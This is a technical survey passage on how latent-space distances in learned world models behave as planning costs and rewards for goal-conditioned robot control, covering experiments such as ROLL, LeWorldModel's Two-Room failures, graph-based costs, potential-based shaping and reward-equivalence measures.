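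Average success rates could hide disagreement between encoders, so the results have to be compared goal by goal. Suppose every encoder succeeds on 86% of the goals. Any two encoders will have different outcomes on about 24% of the goals if each fails on its own random 14%, but their outcomes will never differ if they all fail on the same 14%.

Repeating the test with whitened latents would help identify the cause of any disagreement. If two latent spaces differ by an invertible linear map, whitening both leaves only a rotation between them, so their distances agree exactly. If the disagreement disappeared after whitening, that would suggest an unequal stretch, which a designer can correct without retraining. If some remained, it would have to come from a nonlinear distortion like the swirl, or from the encoders keeping different information about the scene.

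## What latent distances track, and whether closeness means progress

All 30 encoders in such an experiment could rank the states in the same order and still be wrong. They might all put a state with the arm in place and the puck across the table closest to the goal. Latent distance works as a reward or planning cost only if it shrinks as the agent gets closer to finishing the task. It can also shrink for other reasons, such as a large object matching the goal image, and which reasons dominate depends on how the encoder learned.

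### Large objects

An autoencoder's training loss adds up pixel errors, so drawing the arm slightly out of place can add more to the loss than leaving out a small puck. Nair and colleagues tested whether latent distance is still a better reward than pixel error. They trained RIG to push a simulated puck, changing only the reward, which was based on Euclidean latent distance, Mahalanobis latent distance or mean squared pixel error. The agent learned faster with the Euclidean reward than with the pixel-error reward, and did far better with it than with the Mahalanobis reward. On each of three simulated tasks, the Euclidean reward matched or beat the other two. They report learning curves from five random seeds, but no table of final scores.

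On a real robot, RIG left the puck 4.5 cm from its target on average over 15 trials, compared with 14.9 cm for an agent rewarded by pixel error. But the pixel-error agent's policy also took images rather than latents as input, so the reward may explain only part of the gap. Nair and colleagues tried distances in an ordinary autoencoder's latent space as a reward, and this often produced no meaningful behaviour. We would expect that result if an autoencoder's distances are arbitrary, but this baseline also chose its practice goals differently from RIG.

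These results don't show whether RIG's distance tracks the puck or the arm. The simulated goals included an arm position, so an agent got credit for matching it. The distance may also give the puck too little weight, because RIG's VAE had a $\beta$ of 5, and in a linear VAE a high $\beta$ shrinks the latent distances of small objects first.

Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *ROLL*, examined this directly. They compared their system with Skew-Fit, which, like RIG, computes its reward from a VAE of the whole image. ROLL removes the arm and the background before computing the reward:

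1. The robot moves at random with no objects on the table, while a program records 2,000 images and learns what the fixed background looks like.
2. In these images, any pixel that differs from the background belongs to the robot. The researchers use such pixels to train a network that finds the robot in an image.
3. Once there are objects on the table, the system deletes the background and the robot, which leaves only the objects.
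4. A second VAE encodes what is left. The reward is the negative squared distance between its latents for the current and goal images, while the policy still receives a latent of the whole scene.

The arm sometimes hides the puck, leaving almost nothing to encode. The researchers therefore added a network with memory that infers the puck's position from earlier frames. When they deleted 85% of the puck's pixels, the estimated position was off by about 1 cm on average, compared with 3.1 cm without the memory.

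On each of five tasks, Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues plotted latent distance against the object's true distance from its place in the goal image. The distance computed from objects alone followed the true distance much more closely than the whole-scene distance did, though each plot uses a single goal image and the paper gives no correlations. ROLL also ended with the object much closer to its target than Skew-Fit did on four of the five tasks. When a goal image showed the arm and the puck in different places, Skew-Fit's policy matched the arm's position and left the puck where it was. The two systems finished about level on the fifth task, opening a door, perhaps because a door fills much more of the image than a puck does.

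ROLL's distance tracks what matters for these tasks because the researchers decided that the robot arm doesn't matter and removed it from the reward. This reward wouldn't help with a task that requires parking the arm.

### Slow variables

A JEPA doesn't reconstruct pixels, so a large object has no direct advantage. Training favours variables that are easy to predict, and a variable that never changes is the easiest. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) tested this on images of three dots, one of which stayed still while another moved with the agent's actions. JEPA encoders captured only the still dot, whether a regularizer or a contrastive loss prevented collapse. They missed the dot that the agent controlled, even though the predictor received the actions.

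In such a latent space, the distance to the goal stays the same whatever the agent does. In the same test, a network trained to infer the action from the images captured the controlled dot but not the still one, which doesn't help to infer the action. A model trained by reconstruction captured both. If the task were to bring the controlled dot to the still one, only the reconstruction model would represent everything the agent needs.

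Controlled experiments in *Predictive Closure* (Levy, 2026) show that a JEPA can represent an unpredictable variable better when it helps to predict others. A traffic light, for example, helps to predict whether cars will stop, so encoding it can lower the total prediction error. Earlier explanations judged each variable by how predictable it is on its own, which suggests that a JEPA would drop the light. The experiments also show that changing one variable's relationships can affect how well the encoder represents the rest. A designer therefore can't tell what a JEPA's distances will reflect by considering each object in the scene separately.

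### Getting stuck in Two-Room

Latent distance can mislead even when an encoder represents the right variable and there is nothing else to represent. You, Tao and colleagues studied LeWorldModel in Two-Room, where the agent is a point that has to pass through a doorway. The image depends only on the agent's position. The planner succeeded in 91% of trials when the goal was 25 steps away in the recording, 66% at 50 steps and 27% at 75. In every failed trial, the agent got stuck far from the goal.

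To see why, they placed the agent at each of 1,882 positions, encoded the image and computed the squared latent distance to the goal. For one goal, they compared this cost with the length of the shortest path through the doorway. The rank correlation was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over all positions, so the cost was no guide to the remaining distance overall. A trial counts as a success once the agent is within 16 pixels of the goal, so for this goal the cost was reliable only at positions where the agent had already succeeded.

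The maps also contained false low-cost regions, places far from the goal with lower costs than their surroundings. In three of the failures, the agent stopped at positions with costs among the lowest 5%, 30% and 3% of the map, with 93, 109 and 83 pixels still to travel. To leave such a region, the planner would have to choose a sequence that ends at a higher predicted cost. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) describes a variant of LeWorldModel's planner that adds up the costs of the last few predicted latents instead of using only the final one. This would favour plans that reach the goal early and stay there, but it would still give an agent in a false low-cost region a reason to stay.

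Li et al. use the term "terminal metric failure" for cases where the latent contains the information the task needs, the distance ranks plans badly, and replacing only the distance improves control. Two-Room meets the first condition. You et al. mapped its latents to two dimensions with three methods that rely on each point's nearest neighbours, and all three recovered the layout of the rooms. Distances on these maps had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 with distances in the room. Two other methods, which rely on long straight-line distances or directions of large variance, folded the room onto itself, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.52.

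Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, trained a small network to control an agent without using any latent distance. It predicts the next action from LeWorldModel's frozen latents for the current state and the goal, along with the number of steps left. It succeeded in every Two-Room trial, compared with 82% to 84% for the usual planner, and in about 99% of cube trials, compared with 67% to 73%. Since the network learned from recorded actions, its success shows that the latents contain the information needed for control, but not that the distances between them are good.

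An earlier version of the controller suggests that getting closer to the goal in latent space does not always mean progress. It could recover the action between two consecutive latents almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.993), but it planned badly when it followed a straight line from the start latent to the goal latent. Points on such a line need not be the latents of any real image.

You et al. conclude that the latents lie near a curved surface. If a corridor's latents formed an almost closed ring of radius 1, states 60 and 300 degrees around the ring from the goal would both be at a straight-line distance of 1 from it. But their distances from the goal along the ring would be 1.05 and 5.24.

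LeWorldModel's regularizer may explain the curvature, though You and colleagues don't discuss this. It pushes the latents to vary equally in all 192 directions, but the agent's position has only two coordinates, so the latents form a two-dimensional sheet. A flat sheet can vary in only two directions, so it has to bend to come closer to the target distribution. The theorem that this kind of training recovers true distances requires equal numbers of latent coordinates and hidden variables, whereas Two-Room has 192 latent coordinates for a two-coordinate position.

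### Measuring along the latents

If nearby latents are reliable and distant ones are not, a planner can build a long distance out of short ones. You and colleagues do this with the Neighborhood Graph Cost, which leaves the encoder, predictor and search unchanged:

1. Encode 5,000 training images, each from a different recording. These latents are the points of the graph.
2. Link two points if each is among the other's 15 nearest, and give the link their Euclidean distance as its length. If the graph falls into separate pieces, join them by the shortest available links.
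3. Compute the shortest path between every pair of points and store the results.
4. During planning, find the four graph points nearest to the goal latent and the four nearest to each predicted final latent.
5. If the predicted latent and the goal are so close that each lies in the other's neighbourhood, use their Euclidean distance. Otherwise, add the distance from the predicted latent to one of its four points, the stored path to one of the goal's four points, and the distance from there to the goal. The cost is the smallest of the 16 possible sums.

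In this method, a search with pullback geodesics takes at most 7% longer than one with Euclidean distance, even though the planner compares thousands of candidates, because nearly all of the computation happens once, before planning.

The table gives success rates in percent. In the last two columns, the simulator carries out every candidate plan and the encoder processes the real final image, so there are no prediction errors. You et al. ran that test on 100 start–goal pairs instead of 300 and left out Reacher.

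| Task | Steps to goal | Euclidean | Graph | Euclidean, perfect predictor | Graph, perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 25 | 91.4 | 99.8 | 84 | 100 |
| Two-Room | 75 | 27.3 | 94.6 | 19 | 100 |
| Reacher | 25 | 99.6 | 99.4 | – | – |
| Reacher | 100 | 80.6 | 100.0 | – | – |
| Cube | 25 | 47.6 | 57.9 | 56 | 76 |
| Cube | 100 | 34.8 | 50.6 | 38 | 74 |
| Push-T | 25 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 94 | 95 |
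| Push-T | 50 | 43.3 | 63.1 | 58 | 84 |
| Push-T | 100 | 12.8 | 27.9 | 13 | 36 |

The graph cost rises when a predicted latent is far from all training latents, so the gain might come merely from steering the planner away from faulty predictions. You et al. tested this by keeping the same points but replacing the path between them with a straight line. In Two-Room at 75 steps, success was 41.3% with the straight line, compared with 94.6% with the original path. In most other settings, the straight-line version did no better than plain Euclidean distance. Searching four times as many candidates raised the success rate of the Euclidean cost by at most 3.2 percentage points.

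The perfect predictor is the stronger test, and in Two-Room it made planning with Euclidean distance worse. With perfect predictions, the planner failed on 16 pairs at 25 steps, including 11 it had solved with the learned predictor. In those 11 trials, the agent stopped beside the doorway because the true latent distance to the goal rises along the way before it falls. You and colleagues suggest that prediction errors had sometimes made the predicted distance lower for moving on than for staying.

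Cube and Push-T remain hard even with the graph and perfect predictions. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but only the second can lift the cube. If the two states are neighbours in latent space, the graph treats them as nearly equivalent. Its links also have the same length in both directions, so it can't represent irreversible actions.

### Is the graph distance any less arbitrary?

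The links are Euclidean distances, so a reparametrization that changes these distances also changes the graph. If the latents lie on a flat sheet without obstacles, the shortest path is close to a straight line, and stretching the sheet by $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ can change which of two goals is closer, as before. The objection that prediction alone leaves distances undetermined therefore still applies to the graph cost.

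Using path lengths does make some rankings harder to reverse. As long as the links stay the same, the limit on how far a linear map can reorder straight-line distances also applies to path lengths. The ring's path lengths of 1.05 and 5.24 would stay in order under any linear map that stretches no direction more than twice as much as any other. The corresponding straight-line distances are both 1, so even the slightest stretch could make either one larger.

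But stretching can also change the links, because it changes which points are neighbours. A single link through the wall can give many states a false short cut. You and colleagues trained LeWorldModel with two more random seeds, and one of the graphs contained two such links. On the 33 start–goal pairs whose shortest path used them, success was 16%, compared with 96% on the other 67. Short cuts also appeared when the graph had fewer points or more neighbours per point. With 60 neighbours instead of 15, success at 75 steps fell from 95.7% to 45.0%.

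Training usually produced usable neighbourhoods. In Two-Room at 75 steps, models from three training seeds and the model that Maes and colleagues released had success rates of 86% to 96% with the graph and 27% to 32% with Euclidean distance. The theory doesn't guarantee that training will produce usable neighbourhoods, and the tests stayed close to the training data: the start and goal images came from recordings that the world model had trained on, although the graph excluded those recordings.

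### Latent distance against a learned critic

Sommer and Schilling prove that two exact models can rank goals in opposite orders, then test how much the planning objective matters in practice. They freeze a world model and train a critic on its latents to estimate the steps left to the goal, with a loss that pulls the estimate toward the shortest times in the recordings. Then they run the same planners with latent distance as the objective and with the critic's estimate.

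The three planners are the cross-entropy method, gradient descent on the actions, and MPPI, which samples plans like the cross-entropy method but averages them with weights that depend on cost. The second world model, PLDM, also trains its encoder and predictor together. Each table cell gives two success rates in percent, first with latent distance and then with the critic.

| Task | World model | Cross-entropy method | MPPI | Gradient descent |
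|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room, 25 steps | LeWorldModel | 84.0 → 100.0 | 70.7 → 95.3 | 94.7 → 96.3 |
| Two-Room, 100 steps | LeWorldModel | 13.3 → 73.0 | 20.0 → 68.0 | 24.0 → 68.0 |
| Two-Room, 100 steps | PLDM | 52.0 → 49.3 | 33.3 → 53.3 | 42.0 → 53.0 |
| Reacher, within 0.1 rad | LeWorldModel | 98.7 → 88.0 | 90.0 → 89.0 | 94.0 → 92.7 |
| Reacher, within 0.05 rad | LeWorldModel | 80.3 → 63.3 | 69.3 → 70.3 | 66.0 → 71.7 |
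| Cube, 100 steps | LeWorldModel | 58.0 → 77.7 | 46.0 → 58.3 | 57.3 → 70.7 |

For distant goals in LeWorldModel's latent space, the critic was clearly better than latent distance with every planner. On PLDM, latent distance was much less misleading, and the critic made almost no difference with the cross-entropy method. The reliability of latent distance therefore depends on the world model as well as the task.

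On Reacher, where the arm can move freely toward a goal 25 steps away, latent distance does better than the critic when the planner is the cross-entropy method. With the other two planners the results are close, and the critic is slightly ahead at the tighter tolerance. The cross-entropy method may be especially good at finding states whose cost the critic underestimates, though Sommer and Schilling don't test this.

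The critic's estimates must be of some use on Reacher, because a planner that Sommer and Schilling trained to improve plans reached success rates of 100.0% and 95.3% at the two tolerances, and its only information about the goal came from the critic's value and its gradient. With the same kind of critic, the planner also reached 94.0% on PLDM at 100 steps, compared with 49.3% for the cross-entropy method. A low success rate can therefore reflect a poor match between the cost and the search method rather than a poor cost.

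The cube figures overstate performance because in 45.3% of the trials the cube started close enough to its target that an agent would have succeeded by doing nothing. Of the possible improvement over that baseline, the cross-entropy method achieved 23.2% with latent distance and 59.2% with the critic.

### How far plain latent distance reaches

You et al. also sorted their trials by the physical distance between start and goal. In the nearest fifth, trials using Euclidean latent distance succeeded 99.8% of the time in Two-Room and 99.6% in Reacher. In the farthest fifth, the rates were 7.6% and 60%. On Cube and Push-T, the graph almost never improved the success rate in the nearest fifth and improved it most in the two farthest fifths. Across all four tasks, the typical latent distance rose with physical distance only over a short range and then levelled off.

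For nearby goals, there is little reason to replace Euclidean distance if the agent moves smoothly, no obstacle is in the way and everything that varies in the image is part of the goal. Nearness alone isn't enough, since fewer than half of the cube trials succeeded with Euclidean distance even when goals were only 25 steps away. Some failures remained even after You and colleagues corrected both the distance and the predictions.

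Scores for easy tasks also depend on how researchers count success. On Reacher at 25 steps, Euclidean distance scored 99.6% in the main test of You and colleagues, 86.0% when they ran the same model under LeWorldModel's original rules, and about 70% in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. Under the original rules, a shoulder that has turned a full circle counts as out of position, although the image is identical, and the arm starts with a velocity that a single image can't show. The graph cost scored 84.0% under those rules, so neither cost was clearly better.

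For distant goals, a cost can combine the two kinds of distance, as the graph cost does by switching to Euclidean distance near the goal. To decide where to switch, a designer can take a successful recording and plot each frame's latent distance to the last frame against the number of steps left. Where the curve flattens or reverses, Euclidean distance no longer indicates progress. But the arm and the puck usually approach their goal positions together in such a recording, so the curve can look normal even if the distance doesn't depend on the puck's position. To detect this, the designer needs images in which only the puck has moved.

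## When a change of geometry changes what the agent does

Two encoders can give different distances and still lead an agent to the same behaviour. Encoders that differ only by a rotation give the same distances and the same plans, as in the planning theorem of Klindt and colleagues. If they differ by a stretch or a swirl, the effect on behaviour depends on how the agent uses the distance and whether it can reach the goal exactly.

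### When the agent can match the goal exactly

Suppose a planner minimizes only the final distance to the goal latent, as LeWorldModel's does, and some available plan ends exactly there. That plan's final distance is zero, the lowest possible, and stays zero after any invertible change of latent coordinates. Any distance that is zero only at the goal latent therefore has the same optimal plans. But if the encoder ignores the block, the distance can also be zero when the block is in the wrong place, so an optimal plan is no longer guaranteed to put the block in the right place.

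Planners satisfy this condition less often than one might expect. LeWorldModel's planner looks 25 time steps ahead, so if the goal is 100 steps away, the planner must choose among outcomes that all fall short of it.

The predicted match with the goal also has to occur in the real environment. Sommer and Schilling, in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, found that LeWorldModel sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to the arm after a grasp that missed it, so a predicted latent can match the goal even though the real cube hasn't moved. Fine-tuning the world model on such failures and retraining their planner raised success on nearby cube goals from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM.

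Squaring the distance makes no difference to a planner that predicts a single outcome for each plan, but it can change the choice of one that averages over several possible outcomes. Suppose one plan reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends at a distance of 4, while another always ends at 2.5. The risky plan has the lower average distance (2 against 2.5), but the safe plan has the lower average squared distance (6.25 against 8). Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the general point that knowing only the order of outcomes is not enough to choose between plans in an environment with chance.

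### When the agent has to accept a mismatch

Suppose the agent has time to get either the block or the arm into position, but not both. One plan leaves a block error of 0 and an arm error of 3, and the other leaves a block error of 2 and an arm error of 0. If the latent distance weights both errors equally, the plans end at distances of 3 and 2, so the planner chooses the second and leaves the block out of place. If another encoder doubles block errors, the distances are 3 and 4, and the planner chooses the first. The planner prefers the first plan whenever the encoder weights block errors more than 1.5 times as heavily as arm errors.

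Both distances are zero only when the block and the arm are both in place, so a planner that could reach that state would behave identically under either. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem for learned rewards. A user ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, but the agent has learned the ranking A, C, B. As long as the agent can reach A, nobody notices the error. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome. A latent-distance reward can likewise pass every test with reachable goals and fail when someone photographs the goal under different lighting or with the arm in a pose it can't reach while holding the block.

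### When distances add up over time

RIG's reward penalizes distance from the goal at every step, so the states along the way matter too. Suppose the agent starts with a block error of 2 and an arm error of 3 and can correct either one completely in a single step. It reaches the goal in two steps whichever it corrects first. Correcting the arm first leaves a distance of 2 after one step, while correcting the block first leaves a distance of 3, so the best policy corrects the arm first. If the encoder doubles block errors, these distances become 4 and 3, and the best policy corrects the block first.

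Here only the order of the work changes, but geometry can also determine whether the agent goes to the goal at all. Suppose the agent is at distance 1 from the goal, on the wrong side of a wall. The way round leads through five states at distance 4, and then the agent can stay at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying put forever costs

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.9^t\times1=10,$$

while going round costs $4\times(1-0.9^5)/0.1\approx16.4$. The optimal policy is never to reach the goal. If another encoder puts the five states at distance 2, going round costs only 8.2 and becomes optimal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent goes round under both encoders, because staying put costs 100 and the longer distances add up to only about 20.

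Some changes of geometry don't affect which route is best, even when distances are summed over time. A shortest route still gives the lowest sum if every action has one definite outcome and the distance always increases with the number of steps left to the goal, even if not in proportion. No action can reduce the number of steps left by more than one, so an agent on a shortest route is always at the lowest distance it could have reached by then.

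Adding a constant to the reward can change which behavior is optimal if the episode ends at the goal. A reward of 5 minus the distance gives an agent 4 per step for waiting at distance 1, but nothing more once it arrives. Durugkar, Tec and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, suspect that this is why FAIRL, an imitation method whose reward is positive near the target, failed on their robot tasks. When they rescaled its reward to be always negative, it did about as well as their own method. RIG's reward is never positive, so the agent can't gain reward by waiting outside the goal, though waiting may still give a higher total reward than a long detour, as in the example with the wall.

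### Distance as a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add guidance to a reward without changing which policy is optimal. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and for each step from $s$ to $s'$ adds

$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward. Over $T$ steps, the discounted additions come to

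$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because the potential of every intermediate state appears twice, with opposite signs and the same power of $\gamma$. If the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below one, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which no policy can change.

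A designer can therefore give a sparse reward of 1 for reaching the goal and use the negative latent distance, $\Phi(s)=-\|e(s)-e(g)\|$, as the potential. In the two-step example, the additions come to $\sqrt{13}\approx3.6$ whether the agent corrects the block or the arm first. Doubling block errors raises the total to 5 for both orders. In the example with the wall, the additions come to 1 whether the agent stays put or goes round, so the choice depends only on the sparse reward, and the agent goes round.

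Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of addition can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Klassen (2016) illustrates this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on their paper. An agent on a bicycle loses 1 per step and gets 3 extra for each step in the right direction, so it gets more reward by riding in circles than by going to the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this happen in 1998, when their simulated cyclist drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A latent-distance reward would have the same fault if it rewarded every decrease in distance without penalising increases.

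If an episode ends after $T$ steps, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ does not vanish, so Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues require the potential to be zero in terminal states. The negative latent distance is zero if the episode ends exactly at the goal, but not if it ends as soon as the agent is close enough. In the second case, the agent earns a little more for ending at a smaller latent distance, so the geometry affects the optimum again unless the designer sets the potential to zero in terminal states.

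A bigger difficulty is that the geometry still determines what counts as reaching the goal, even though shaping makes the guidance harmless. The user supplied a goal image because no instrument detects success. Suppose the program therefore gives the sparse reward when the latent distance to that image falls below 3.5. With equal weights, both outcomes in the earlier example count as success, at distances of 3 and 2. With block errors doubled, only the outcome with the block in place counts.

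### Which rewards are equivalent

Two rewards can agree on the best policy but rank the others differently. According to a theorem used in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), they rank all policies in the same order exactly when you can turn one into the other by some combination of potential-based shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same.

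Applied to RIG's reward, the theorem is very restrictive. Suppose every action has one definite outcome, and the agent can stay where it is and get from the start to every state, including the goal. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances to the goal under two encoders. If the two rewards rank all policies alike, then for some positive $c$ and some potential $\Phi$, every possible step from $s$ to $s'$ satisfies

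$$-d_2(s')=-c\,d_1(s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Staying at $s'$ gives the same equation with $\Phi(s')$ in place of $\Phi(s)$, so the two potentials are equal. Repeating this along every route shows that $\Phi$ is constant. Both distances are zero at the goal, so the constant is zero and $d_2=c\,d_1$. The two encoders' distances to the goal can therefore differ only by a common factor. Rotating the latent space or scaling it uniformly meets this condition, but stretching it by different amounts in different directions generally doesn't.

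Preserving only the optimal policies is much easier than preserving the whole order of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that a new reward keeps the same optimal policies if each state can be assigned a value that the previously optimal actions attain and all other actions fall short of. They add that learning algorithms may not find the best policy in practice, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole order.

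Gleave and colleagues measure how far two rewards are from equivalence without training a policy. Their method, EPIC, removes any shaping from both rewards and computes their correlation $\rho$ over a chosen collection of transitions. The EPIC distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is zero for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale. They prove that an agent trained on reward $R_B$ instead of $R_A$ loses at most

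$$\frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

in discounted reward under $R_A$. The factor $K$ is at least 1 and grows if the chosen transitions poorly cover those that the agents actually make.

The bound is loose. A correlation of 0.98 gives an EPIC distance of 0.1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound on the loss is then at least 160 times the typical size of the reward, while an agent that received a reward of that size at every step would collect only 100 times that size in total. *STARC* proposes distances that give both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and shows that EPIC gives neither under the paper's definition of loss. However, STARC distances require knowledge of how actions change the state. Before training an agent on the rewards from two separately trained encoders, one could use either kind of distance to measure how much those rewards differ.

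### Same optimum, different search

An agent that never finds the optimum gains little from a guarantee about it. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that uses the potential as its initial estimate of each state's value. A latent distance used as a potential is therefore an initial guess at each state's value, and stretching the latent space changes that guess.

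The best potential is the optimal value function. Klassen points out that with this potential, the value left to learn is zero in every state, which makes learning easy. Ng and colleagues approximated it in a grid world where the agent loses 1 per step and a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. Their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, and they found that potentials of this kind could reduce learning time substantially. With a poor potential, the agent first explores the states whose value the potential overestimates, and has to unlearn those estimates.

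A planner with limited compute has a similar problem. Suppose its cost is $x^2+y^2$, where $x$ and $y$ are the block and arm errors that a plan leaves, and it can adjust each directly. Gradient descent with the right step size reaches the minimum in one step. If the encoder stretches block errors tenfold, the cost becomes $100x^2+y^2$. The minimum is in the same place, but even the best fixed step size reduces the errors by only about 2% per step, because a larger step would overshoot along the block direction. After 30 steps, 55% of the original errors remain. Planners can also get trapped in false low-cost regions, as LeWorldModel's did in Two-Room.

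Whether such differences affect a success rate depends on the threshold. If a trial counts as successful with a block error of up to 2.5 and an arm error of up to 3.5, the outcomes with errors (0, 3) and (2, 0) both pass, so switching between them doesn't change the score. If the block error has to be within 1, only the first passes. A tighter threshold can also change which objective looks better. In Sommer and Schilling's trials on Reacher with PLDM, at a tolerance of 0.1 rad, gradient descent succeeded 94.3% of the time with latent distance and 92.7% with their learned critic. At 0.05 rad, the rates were 66.0% and 68.7%. The order also reversed with LeWorldModel, though the gaps are only a few points.

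### Do dense distance rewards help in practice?

Valieva and Banerjee (2025), in *Quasipseudometric Value Functions with Dense Rewards*, compared several uses of distance on 12 simulated tasks with a robot arm or hand. The sparse reward was 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. In two versions, the potential was an estimate of the discounted number of steps left, calculated from an angle or a Euclidean distance. In another, the potential was the negative Euclidean distance itself. They also tested the tasks' standard dense rewards, which are based on Euclidean distance and use no potential.

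| Addition to or replacement for the sparse reward | Tasks learned significantly better | Tasks learned significantly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Potential from an angle, converted to steps | 4 | 0 |
| Potential from Euclidean distance, converted to steps | 1 | 0 |
| Potential from Euclidean distance, not converted | none reported | 6 |
| Standard dense reward | 0 | 12 |

The third row is the clearest evidence that geometry matters even when the optimal policy stays the same. Shaping preserves that policy whichever potential the designer uses, but an ill-suited potential slowed learning on half the tasks. Valieva and Banerjee attribute this to potentials that overestimate the remaining cost, which can violate the triangle inequality that their networks enforce. That can't be the whole explanation, because the converted Euclidean potential met their condition in only 47% of cases on a pushing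 task and did no significant harm there. They also chose the scale of the conversion by how well it performed. When they reused that scale with a second type of network, the angle-based potential slowed learning on at least one task.

The last row is harder to interpret, because Durugkar and colleagues found nearly the opposite on the four arm tasks. A reward equal to the negative Euclidean distance sped up learning on reaching, pushing and pick-and-place, and made little difference on sliding, where the robot strikes an object once and waits for it to stop. Both groups trained on recorded attempts relabelled with the goals the robot had happened to reach, so relabelling alone doesn't explain the conflict. The choice of networks might explain it. Valieva and Banerjee show that the value function of a summed Euclidean reward can violate the triangle inequality, so their networks may have been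 unable to represent it, while Durugkar and colleagues used a standard algorithm.

Euclidean distance suited those arm tasks because, as Durugkar and colleagues note, it was proportional to the number of steps the agent should need. They also tested a grid world in which the goal lies inside a room and the agent has to walk round to the door. With a reward equivalent to negative Euclidean distance, the agent never reached the goal, even with up to five times as much experience as their own method had. Their method learns a potential that is as high as possible at the goal compared with the states the agent visits, but changes by at most 1 per step. With this method, the agent reached the goal quickly. They report that the potential worked well both for shaping and directly as a reward, so how the agent uses a distance seems to matter much less once the distance follows the number of steps.

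Both groups computed distances from the simulator's coordinates rather than from a learned latent space. Physical distances already have problems with walls and rotations, and latent distances add the encoder's distortions, so these experiments probably understate the risk of using a latent distance as a dense reward.

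## How much of the goal the designer fixes

A user who supplies a goal image chooses one point in latent space, the point where the distance is zero. How the distance weighs a misplaced block against a misplaced arm depends on the encoder. For linear changes of the latent space, we can count how many numbers this leaves open. An invertible matrix $A$ changes the squared length of a displacement $\Delta$ to

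$$\|A\Delta\|^2=\Delta^\top M\Delta,\qquad M=A^\top A.$$

Rotating the latents after applying $A$ leaves $M$ the same, so $M$ contains everything about $A$ that affects distances. $M$ is symmetric, so in $d$ dimensions it has $d(d+1)/2$ free numbers. In two dimensions, these are two stretch factors and the angle of the axes they act along. LeWorldModel's latents have 192 dimensions, so $M$ has $192\times193/2=18{,}528$ free numbers, and the goal image sets none of them. Nonlinear changes such as the swirl add infinitely many more free numbers.

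The count overstates how much a user would have to specify. The state in Push-T has five numbers, two each for the positions of the agent and the block and one for the block's angle. Close to a given goal, latents change almost linearly with these five, so only $5\times6/2=15$ numbers affect the ranking of near misses. But few users could state even those 15, which include how many pixels of error in the block's position are as bad as one degree of error in its angle.

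### Who sets the numbers

Whitening sets $M$ to the inverse of the latents' covariance over the training data, so its entries depend on the choices of whoever recorded the data. Other decisions also affect them, as the table shows.

| Choice | Who or what decides | Can anyone foresee the effect on distances? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whoever records it, often with a script or an existing policy | Partly: under whitening, a quantity that varies more counts for less per unit |
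| Objective | The researcher, usually to improve prediction or prevent collapse | Partly: theorems cover idealized cases |
| Regularization weight | The researcher, by default or by trial | Exactly in some linear models, hardly at all in deep ones |
| Latent dimension | Often the width of a standard network | Roughly: too few coordinates lose information, but the content of extra ones is open |
| Augmentation | The researcher, from knowledge of the images | Partly: theory predicts which differences vanish, not how the rest compare |
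| Norm | The researcher, usually to match the prediction loss | Yes, once the latents exist |
| Success threshold | The author of the benchmark, or the user | Yes: it changes no distance, only which distances count as success |
| Seed | A random-number generator | No |
| Stopping time | The researcher, when results stop improving or time runs out | Hardly |

LeWorldModel shows how little of this concerns the goal. Its training data came from a simple script for Two-Room, a script supplied with the benchmark for the cube, expert recordings from earlier work for Push-T, and a trained policy for Reacher. Its 192 latent dimensions match the width of the smallest standard version of its image network. Maes and colleagues tested other sizes and found that success dropped with fewer than about 184 dimensions and hardly rose with more.

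They judged the regularization weight $\lambda$ by success rate too. On Push-T, success stayed above 80% for every weight they tried from 0.01 to 0.2, and they used 0.1. Three training seeds gave an average success rate of 96.0% with a spread of 2.8 points, or between one and two of the 50 test trials. These results show that planning works across different settings, but not that the encoders agree on distances. When settings succeed equally often, a designer who tunes for success has no reason to prefer one geometry over another.

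Training can also produce a geometric property that no part of the loss encourages. Maes and colleagues found that the latents' paths through time on Push-T became straighter during training, and ended up straighter than those of PLDM, whose loss has a term for smoothness over time. They suggest that this happens because SIGReg constrains the latents at each time step separately and does not constrain their arrangement over time. They think the straightness helps planning. The choice of when to stop training therefore affects how straight the paths are, and it can also affect what the latents contain. When Maes and colleagues decoded latents from early in training, the images showed mostly features that change slowly.

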